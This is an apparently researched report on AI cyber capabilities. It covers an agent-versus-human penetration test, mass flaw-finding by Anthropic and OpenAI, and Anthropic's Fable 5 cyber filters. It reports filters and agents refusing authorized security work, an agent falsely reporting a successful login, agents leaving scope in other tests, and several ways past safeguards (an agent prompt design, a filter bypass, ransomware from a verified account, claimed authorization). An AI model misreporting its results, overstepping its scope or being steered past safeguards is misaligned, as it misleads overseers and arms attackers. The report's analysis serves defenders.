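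Each finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity. Severity ranged from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. For complexity, the researchers rated how hard the flaw was to detect and how hard it was to exploit. A tester who exploited the flaw received the sum of the two ratings, while one who only confirmed its presence received the detection rating minus a fifth of the exploit rating. A critical flaw rated 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation would therefore earn 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points if exploited and 4 − 1 + 8 = 11 if only confirmed.

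The researchers acknowledged that rewarding complex exploits departs from normal practice, in which testers favor flaws that are easy to exploit because criminals will find those first.

| Rank of 15 | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest-scoring human | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
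| 3 | Second-highest human | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The people who designed the scoring also built the agent, which is a reason for caution, but the result does not depend much on the weights they chose. That version would still be second if ranked by severity alone, and third if ranked by complexity alone or by the number of valid findings. The small number of participants is a bigger limitation, since ten different professionals might have done noticeably better or worse.

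GPT-5's performance depended heavily on the software around it. It beat five of the ten humans when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex, and none in CyAgent. Yet on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, it scored about the same in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and keep working in a large, messy environment. A developer that tests its model only on puzzles, or with basic software around it, could therefore underestimate how well the model would do in a real intrusion.

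### False alarms, missed flaws and refusals

Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. The mixed version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, two of them false, and the GPT-5 version submitted five false ones. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed immediately.

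ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with tasks that required clicking around a screen. Eight of the professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control tool called TinyPilot. ARTEMIS looked up the tool's known flaws, reported minor configuration errors and moved on. Its reliance on text helped with another server, whose encryption was so old that modern browsers would not open its page. The humans gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line, ignored the security warning and exploited a flaw that no professional had found there.

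To find out why ARTEMIS missed some flaws, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four that humans had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint. They inferred that it mainly struggled to recognize promising patterns, since it could usually carry out the attack once it knew what to look for. This suggests that in 2025 an agent paired with an experienced tester might have done considerably better than the same agent alone, though the study did not test this.

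Three of the existing agents found nothing. One stalled during reconnaissance, and the other two, Anthropic's Claude Code and a research system called MAPTA, refused the task even though the university had authorized it. ARTEMIS ran on the same models and met no refusals, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to the agents' prompts and surrounding software. The refusals therefore stopped authorized researchers only when they used tools as supplied. A criminal with similar skills could presumably also have avoided the refusals by building their own tool. A separate blocking classifier might be harder to get around this way.

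A member of the research team watched each session throughout and could end it at any moment, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that the university's defenses would otherwise have stopped, so the study provides little evidence about whether an agent could avoid detection. No agent left its scope, although agents have done so in other authorized tests, including some on AISI's own ranges. ARTEMIS's findings ranked it above nine professionals, and the university fixed every flaw before the study appeared.

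### Commercial products and the cost of a test

Companies already sell autonomous penetration testing. Lin and colleagues give XBOW as an example and describe such closed products as useful but inaccessible to many organizations. They did not include XBOW in their comparison, so their ranking is not evidence for or against it. A vendor's own success rate would be a poor substitute, because the vendor chooses the targets and has little reason to advertise false alarms. A buyer would learn more from a trial on its own network that counts false findings and compares the results with those of a human test.

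Low cost is the main attraction of autonomous penetration testing, but cost comparisons are easy to get wrong. The abstract of the university study mentions a second-place result and a cost of $18 an hour, but these come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and came seventh, and nearly half its findings were false. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional.

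The $60 hourly rate is a wage, based on the average American penetration tester's pay of $125,034 a year. A testing firm would charge its clients more, to cover overheads and profit. Lin and colleagues say most penetration tests last one to two weeks, which would mean roughly $2,400 to $4,800 in wages for one full-time tester.

| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, median | 15.4 hours | $168 in model use |
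| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, median | 42.6 hours | $429 in model use |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5, university network | 16 hours | $291 in model use |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models, university network | 16 hours | $944 in model use |
| Professional in the university study | About 10 hours | $2,000 flat fee |
| Employed tester, typical full test | 1–2 weeks | About $2,400–$4,800 in wages |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 to take over a hardened simulated network, less than three hours of a professional's wages. But the run produced a single hash, while the wages in the last row pay for a search of the whole scope and usually a written report.

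The university study allows a closer comparison because humans and agents worked on the same machines. Over the ten scored hours, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $30 per valid finding and the mixed version about $66. The professionals averaged about $87 at the $60 wage, or $290 at the fee they actually received. The agents were cheaper per valid finding, but somebody also has to check the false findings, and a count of findings gives equal weight to trivial and critical flaws.

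The model costs also exclude supervision. Paying one person $60 an hour to watch the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS for all 16 hours would have cost $960, more than three times as much as the model. Testing would then have cost $78 an hour, more than a professional's work. Supervision at the same rate would have added $924 to the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. If one person could safely watch ten agents at once, this would fall to about $92 a run, and an organization could afford to test far more often than once a year. The savings depend heavily on how far owners can trust an agent to stay within its scope without someone watching every command.

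## Finding and patching flaws at scale: Project Glasswing and the Linux kernel

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used their most capable models to search software that much of the world depends on, and found thousands of flaws. This is strong evidence that models with dangerous cyber abilities can also do defensive work on a large scale. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the searches have given many maintainers, the people responsible for a program's code, more reports than they can handle.

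### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Suppose an image viewer reads a picture's width from the file and sets aside that much memory without checking that the width is correct. An AI model reading the code detects that the check is missing and records a candidate flaw. It reproduces the flaw by making a picture with a false width, which crashes the viewer. It then proves that the flaw is exploitable by arranging the picture's data so that the viewer runs a command hidden in the picture.

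Next, the model writes a fix that checks the width. It tests the fix by confirming that the malicious picture no longer works and that ordinary pictures still open. The finder discloses the flaw privately to the maintainers, who review the patch and release it. Users are safe only after they install the new version.

| Step | What it achieves | Does it need an ability named in OpenAI's cyber thresholds? |
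|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate | Shows that a flaw may exist | Yes, discovery |
| Reproduce it | Shows that the flaw is real | Partly: it confirms a discovery but is not yet an exploit |
| Prove it exploitable | Shows what an attacker could gain | Yes, exploitation |
| Write a fix | Removes the flaw from the code | No |
| Test the fix | Shows that the flaw is gone and the program still works | No, though the test may rerun the exploit |
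| Disclose | Lets maintainers review and release the patch | No |
| Deploy | Protects users | No |

A model that only reads code can easily raise a false alarm, because a check elsewhere in the program may already block the malicious input. Running the program settles whether the flaw is real. An exploit also shows how serious the flaw is, since many real flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the model built an exploit that forged security certificates, which would let a criminal host a convincing fake of a bank's website. The exploit left little doubt that the repair was urgent, and the flaw now has a patch.

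### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested the technical part of this sequence in its AI Cyber Challenge. For the August 2025 final, seven teams built systems that searched open-source programs for about 143 hours with no human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the organizers planted 63 flaws in real software, most of them handmade imitations of old ones. To prove a flaw, a system needed only an input that made the program misbehave, such as by crashing, rather than a full exploit. A patch earned three to six points and a proof one or two, because a patch saves developers more work.

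Together, the teams found 54 (86%) of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

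Repairing a flaw probably cost well above the $152 that DARPA gives as the average cost per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof, a patch, a verdict on an existing bug report, or a bundle linking several of these. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. One team working alone would have spent less, since all seven were looking for the same flaws. The teams also avoided the difficult step of persuading maintainers to accept patches for the 43 planted flaws.

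### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to find flaws in widely used software. It gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had completed AISI's range The Last Ones. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it did not think anyone had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and it wanted defenders to fix their software before other developers released similar models.

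On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists power, water, health care, communications and hardware among their industries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the expansion brought the total to roughly 200. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its tiered access program for security professionals.

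According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, Cloudflare, an early partner that runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and said the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla, another early partner, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

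Anthropic released its overall count in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software itself. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, were rated high or critical severity.

The 129,000 is a rough figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that it comes from 33 reports supplied by only some of the partners. The organizations also sorted their findings differently, so one may have rated a flaw "high" that another would have rated "medium". A few very large companies could account for most of the total. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. If each report came from a different partner,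 about a sixth of the 200 replied, so multiplying by five assumes that the other partners found nearly as much on average. That seems generous, because three-quarters of the partners joined only in June and organizations with impressive results have more reason to reply. The Next Web had objected to Anthropic's earlier totals because the company reported them itself and outside researchers could not check them.

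### How many of the flaws have been fixed

Fewer than half of the organizations told Anthropic how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way, so the survey gives no overall patch rate. Companies that own their code appear to be patching heavily. Mozilla made 271 fixes. Microsoft expected its regular patch releases to keep growing for some time, and Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* linked that growth to the company's findings with Mythos Preview. Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a less capable Anthropic model, helped users patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

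The open-source record is much worse. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the outcomes of findings from its own open-source scans, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of it. The table adds to this comparison the number of reports awaiting a fix. The September number comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November number comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

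| Anthropic's open-source findings | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including unreviewed candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | About 1,650 |

Maintainers had never seen most of the findings, so it is unfair to judge them by the 217 fixes, which are only 0.6% of the total. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The reports that maintainers had already received are a better measure. In September, more than 2,000 of these were waiting for a fix, and the ledger gained only 15 fixes over the next two months.

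The ledger probably omits some repairs, because Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk, and a duplicate may be a flaw that somebody else found and fixed first. VulnCheck counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in public vulnerability records, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. VulnCheck is a security vendor with a commercial interest in this market, but anyone can check most of its figures against the ledger. Its conclusion that the danger was exaggerated is weaker. It notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, but the number would also be low if defenders were fixing the flaws before attackers could use them.

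Anthropic's accuracy figures apply mainly to findings that people have checked. By May, the company and six security firms had assessed 1,752 findings rated high or critical and confirmed more than 90% of them. The rate in the ledger is now 94.2%. Anthropic has since begun passing some of the checking to maintainers. It launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a verdict. One project is a small sample, but a maintainer who has to reject more than half of the reports gains much less from the search than one would expect from the 94.2% rate.

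### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI tried to do more of the checking before it contacted anyone. In mid-October 2026, it ran an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in Android phones and much of the world's cloud infrastructure. The search used the model it released in November as GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a small group of vetted customers. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so one group of AI agents first picked out the roughly 7% that mattered for security and could be reached by an ordinary user's programs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes what followed.

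A second group of agents read that code and produced 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 (about 75%) in 30 hours. The candidates they did not reproduce were not necessarily false. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes only 3% of them to mistaken analysis by the model.

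Agents then tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines with standard protections switched on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary account root access, which is full control of the machine. Some exploits used the same flaw, so together they covered 948 distinct flaws. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine to use them, so they correspond to the privilege escalation step of an intrusion. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw, not counting the wages of the people who reviewed the results.

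Even exploits that worked needed review. In an early run, agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the assigned one. Patching the assigned flaw would have left the flaw they had actually exploited unfixed. OpenAI added an independent check for this, and its researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to maintainers.

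The agents also proposed a patch for each of the 948 flaws. They had the relevant source code and instructions to follow the style of nearby code, run automatic checks and look for variants of the same mistake. OpenAI cautioned that experts must still validate the patches and that some may need changes to avoid slowing or breaking other parts of the system, according to Mediafax's *Studiu OpenAI. Un sistem de inteligență artificială identifică aproape 1.000 de vulnerabilități*. By November 5, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was gradually passing on the rest, CNA reported.

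When OpenAI's scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, the kernel's developers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws, and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. Other people had probably found these 360 flaws independently, because OpenAI counted 588 flaws as previously unknown, which leaves the same total of 360. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models could find them too, which makes slow repairs more dangerous.

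The run is close to the most demanding case of automated patching under OpenAI's thresholds. The agents discovered hundreds of zero-days and wrote exploits for them, as the Critical level's zero-day clause describes. The run covered only one system, but GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. OpenAI says Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of these flaws by the time of the announcement. OpenAI classified the model as Critical.

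### How Linux maintainers have responded

Kernel maintainers had struggled with AI-generated reports well before OpenAI's search. After Glasswing's launch, the Linux news site LWN warned that more security reports would mean more work for people who already had too much. The kernel's security mailing list had become "unmanageable" earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*, and developers began dropping support for old hardware partly because its code drew many reports but had few users. Elsewhere in open source, some developers reportedly asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

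By November the mood had improved a little. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, wrote on November 8 that AI fixes had driven much of that week's update. He said the maintainer of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, had reported that fixes there were arriving faster than new bug reports. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes his reaction, "that sounds lovely if true". Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. He was discussing AI fixes in general, not OpenAI's 304 findings specifically.

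### Has the bottleneck moved?

Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws has replaced finding them as the bottleneck in cybersecurity, and OpenAI calls automated patch writing essential. Both companies sell tools for this work and benefit from the claim. The evidence mostly supports it, but a large part of the backlog consists of candidate flaws that no person has checked, and some will turn out like curl's 19. For open-source software, finding candidates has become easy, but establishing which ones deserve a maintainer's time still takes a lot of work.

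Writing the patch no longer seems to be the slowest step. The systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes on average, and OpenAI's agents proposed 948 patches in a single project. The delays come when someone has to decide whether a patch is right, and their length depends heavily on who maintains the code. Mozilla pays engineers to update and release Firefox, and it quickly fixed most of the flaws OpenAI found. A volunteer may have only a few evenings a month and no obligation to read a stranger's report. In August, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, but many projects lack people to review Claude's work.

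Deploying patches takes even longer. An American health research official said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that health care organizations took 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw. OpenAI's researchers expect that less capable models may also be able to write exploits for publicly known flaws. They advise assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched machine effectively has full control of it. Finding flaws faster could therefore leave a hospital worse off for a time, if it makes hundreds of flaws public and the hospital takes more than a year to install the patches.

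### Would a patch-only service avoid the thresholds?

AI developers can help defenders without giving them an attack tool by limiting what users receive from the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if users can receive only a patch or an alert. Claude Security now scans customers' code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It returns each finding with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but customers cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. A person must approve every patch.

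Offering a model only through such a service would not bring it below OpenAI's thresholds, because its abilities would be the same. The duties to guard against theft and misalignment would also still apply. But the restriction would make it much easier to argue that the safeguards against misuse are sufficient, since an outsider could never ask the model for an intrusion.

Some risk would remain, because an attacker could use a finding and its patch to locate the flaw. Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code and submit it. The attacker would still have to build an exploit, but that step is getting easier to automate. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, a model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must build a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, or 17%, the best result at the time. GPT-6 Cyber later reached 48.5%,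 according to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*, though the two tests may have used different settings. Withholding exploits gives less protection as other models become able to write them.

Defenders would also be worse off if nobody wrote exploits. Kernel maintainers would have faced 1,724 reproduced flaws without knowing that at least 948 of them could give an attacker full control. Owners would have less reason to believe a report, and testers could no longer use the simplest check on a patch, which is to rerun the old exploit and see it fail. But a service could build the exploit, use it for ranking and testing, and then keep it private. The owner would receive the patch and perhaps an input that crashes the program. DARPA's final suggests that code can often be repaired without an exploit, since its rules never required more than a crash, and the teams wrote three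 of their 11 patches for real flaws without any proof. The owner would have to trust the service's judgment of severity, which a paying customer may accept more readily than a volunteer who has already rejected 19 reports.

A penetration tester would get very little from such a service. The route to the hypothetical insurance company's claims database relied on a patch that had not been installed, an editable script and a stored password. A new patch to a program's source code would have fixed none of these.

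## Claude Fable 5's filters and the penetration testers they block

A penetration tester who gets little from a patch-only service might try Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with blocking classifiers added as filters. When they detect a cyber task that Anthropic wants to block, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks, the filters kept it from making any progress, though nobody tried to get around them. Stopping a criminal this way is the right result, but the filters would also have stopped a tester with a signed contract.

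### Four categories of request

Anthropic trains the filters to distinguish four categories of cyber request. One of its examples is the bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, programs that wipe data, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
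| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, exploit development, privilege escalation, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, gathering public information, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

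At the hypothetical insurance company, the tester began by scanning the public website and matching its software to known flaws. Both tasks are low-risk dual use, so Fable 5 might have helped. Adapting the exploit, gaining administrator privileges and moving to other machines are high-risk, so the filters should have blocked every step from the web server to the database. Recommending fixes would probably have counted as benign.

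The criminal's last steps, copying the whole database and encrypting the original, are prohibited, and they account for much of what distinguishes him from the tester. Most of the steps the two share fall in the high-risk category.

However, the prohibited category also includes tools that red teams use daily. A red team may need to hide from security software, and it usually uses a command-and-control server to send instructions to the machines it has broken into. The filters should block help with both. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, but it blocks these techniques because they can do so much harm and appear often in real attacks. Under the July rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, verified users of those less capable models could apply to have blocks lifted for high-risk uses, but not for prohibited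 ones.

### The safety margin

The filters also block many requests that Anthropic considers harmless. This is deliberate, because filters that blocked only dangerous-looking requests would miss dangerous ones that looked innocent. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the blocked requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

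Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to test whether her company's website encrypts its connections properly. Anthropic would prefer the model to help, but an attacker looking for a weak point might ask the same thing, so the filters may block her request.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior. If the filters start blocking well before requests become dangerous, a user who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless tasks.

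Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The underlying model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so each request the filters missed could do more harm. Anthropic also wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly, and it admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. This choice mainly hindered programmers and security workers, while most other users got a better model sooner.

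Anthropic extended the blocks within weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way past the filters and used Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it applied export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

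Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

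Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass. But if its comparison with weaker models is right, the new classifier made ordinary programming harder in order to block help that attackers could get elsewhere.

### Flaws that other models cannot find

Anthropic is more lenient about finding flaws than about exploiting them. It wants the filters to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If many other models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks Fable 5 should be able to find and fix it too. Fable 5's help then adds little for an attacker and gives defenders another chance to patch the flaw.

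The line between allowed and blocked searches therefore moves as other developers' models improve. Suppose that in June only Fable 5 can find a subtle memory error in a video player, so searching for it is high-risk. If other developers' models can also find it by August, the same search becomes low-risk.

Better supporting software can also extend what existing models can do. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) describes a company in Prague that reproduced the few cyber capabilities claimed by Anthropic that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller, cheaper model with more sophisticated supporting software.

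This rule is hard to apply to a single request. Nobody knows what flaws a program contains before searching it, so a filter that checks only the request has to rely on a guess. Checking the model's answer provides more information, but Anthropic would still have to estimate whether rival models could have found the same flaw. Anthropic also describes its target as very complex flaws that typically only top experts can identify, so in practice the filters may screen for difficulty instead.

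Under the rule, Fable 5 is supposed to show a flaw to defenders without special access only once attackers could find it with another model. These defenders therefore don't get the head start that Project Glasswing gave its partners.

### Complaints from researchers

Security researchers were complaining about Anthropic's filters before Fable 5 existed. In April 2026, Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got the same error every time. PiunikaWeb reported that once the filters flagged something in a conversation, they could block even a simple follow-up message, and the researcher had to start again. Becker argued that the blocks mostly affected defenders. He said that real attackers run models on their own machines, and that no sophisticated attacker would waste a zero-day by asking Anthropic's public service to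 write the exploit.

Becker was doing work that Anthropic means to block. What happened to the security researcher Graham Helton that month is harder to justify. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer performs actions such as saving a change. The filters blocked the question. A few days later, Anthropic approved him for verified access, which still prohibited things like writing ransomware. He then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, one of the clearest examples of prohibited use. One user's experience can't establish how common either mistake is.

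Anthropic acknowledged on a help page that its filters might flag some legitimate defensive work, and it offered a form for requesting an exemption.

In June, Kate Moussouris, a security researcher known for her work on bug bounties, criticized the export controls on Fable 5 as harmful to American cyber defense. Willison (2026) quotes her account of the tests that led to the controls. Researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using both code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted ones, and the model refused. Moussouris mainly criticized the government, but the refusal is also a problem for Anthropic because programmers use these models to fix bugs, and security flaws are among the most important.

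Anthropic replied that the strictness was temporary. It told Axios in June that it was starting out conservatively and working to improve, according to Axios' later article, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The complaints continued after Anthropic loosened the filters. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a November blog post by a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix with a single line, and then the filters stopped the work. The developer finished it with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. He did not say which Claude model he had used, so it isn't clear which filters were responsible. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allowed security research on systems the user owns. Cornelißen blames the technology rather than the rules, since a filter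 cannot detect who owns a project. He also cites the FBI's view that attackers prefer models without such safeguards, which partly supports Becker.

### How often the filters are wrong

Anthropic's announcements give only indirect evidence about the filters' mistakes. In June, it reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure counts sessions rather than requests, includes filters for biology and for attempts to copy the model, and combines correct blocks with mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests that the filters block). Most sessions also have nothing to do with security, so the overall figure could be low even if the rate is high among people who work in security.

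Independent tests found this pattern in science. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. These figures suggest it refused about 40% of the questions. They show how heavily the filters can affect one field, though they don't directly measure refusals of cyber requests.

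Even a very accurate filter can block mostly legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 cyber requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. The filter therefore blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

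The table compares this with an equally hypothetical looser filter, which stops 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones.

| Invented example | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 950 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Legitimate share of all blocks | 98% | 91% |

The strict filter stops 40 more malicious requests than the looser one, but also 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each additional malicious request. If each mistaken block takes ten minutes to deal with, stopping one more malicious request wastes about 166 hours of legitimate users' work. That would be worthwhile if it prevented a break-in at a hospital, but not if the attacker just switched to another model. A developer choosing the size of a safety margin has to judge whether the extra blocks are worthwhile,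 and needs to know more than the filter's accuracy to do so.

The strict filter still lets 95% of legitimate requests through. That may be tolerable for someone asking a single question, but it would be much worse for an autonomous agent that makes hundreds of requests in one task. If each request had an independent 5% chance of being mistakenly blocked, an agent would have a 0.6% chance of making 100 requests without a block. Mistaken blocks probably cluster in certain tasks, so many agents would do better than this and some would fail every time.

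### The filters in later models

Anthropic loosened the filters when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Users can now ask the model to find software flaws, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* predicts that Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session on average. It also claims a 60% reduction in false positives, which is a different measure because interventions include correct blocks. Part of the improvement comes from allowing a kind of request that Anthropic used to block on purpose, so it doesn't necessarily mean the filters have become better at recognizing attackers.

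The loosening does little for penetration testers. Fable 5.1 still routes requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning of compiled programs (those without readable source code) to Anthropic's Opus models. Under the July rules, the Opus models' own filters blocked exploitation and the development of offensive tools by default, so a tester could get a second refusal instead of help from a weaker model.

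Anthropic's false-positive figures may not count these refusals, because Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a block on a benign request. Penetration testing is a high-risk dual-use activity, so a filter that blocks it is working as intended, even if the tester has a contract. The false-positive rate could therefore be zero even if the filters blocked every penetration tester.

The filters may also block some work that Anthropic classifies as benign. In July, Anthropic classified taking malware apart as benign, but the October version of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), warns that the filters may interrupt malware analysis. By December, Anthropic was telling users that they did not need verification to review code, patch known problems or sort security alerts, but might need it to validate exploits or run authorized penetration tests.

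### Why a stated purpose does not settle the matter

A blocked tester might try explaining that she has permission. Cornelißen advises users to say specifically that they are defending their own project, which he thinks works better than a terse request to find flaws. Attackers can say the same thing, so if the filters became more lenient whenever a user claimed authorization, the claim would soon be useless for telling testers from attackers. Attackers posed as authorized testers in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The campaign also weakens Becker's argument that capable attackers avoid commercial models.

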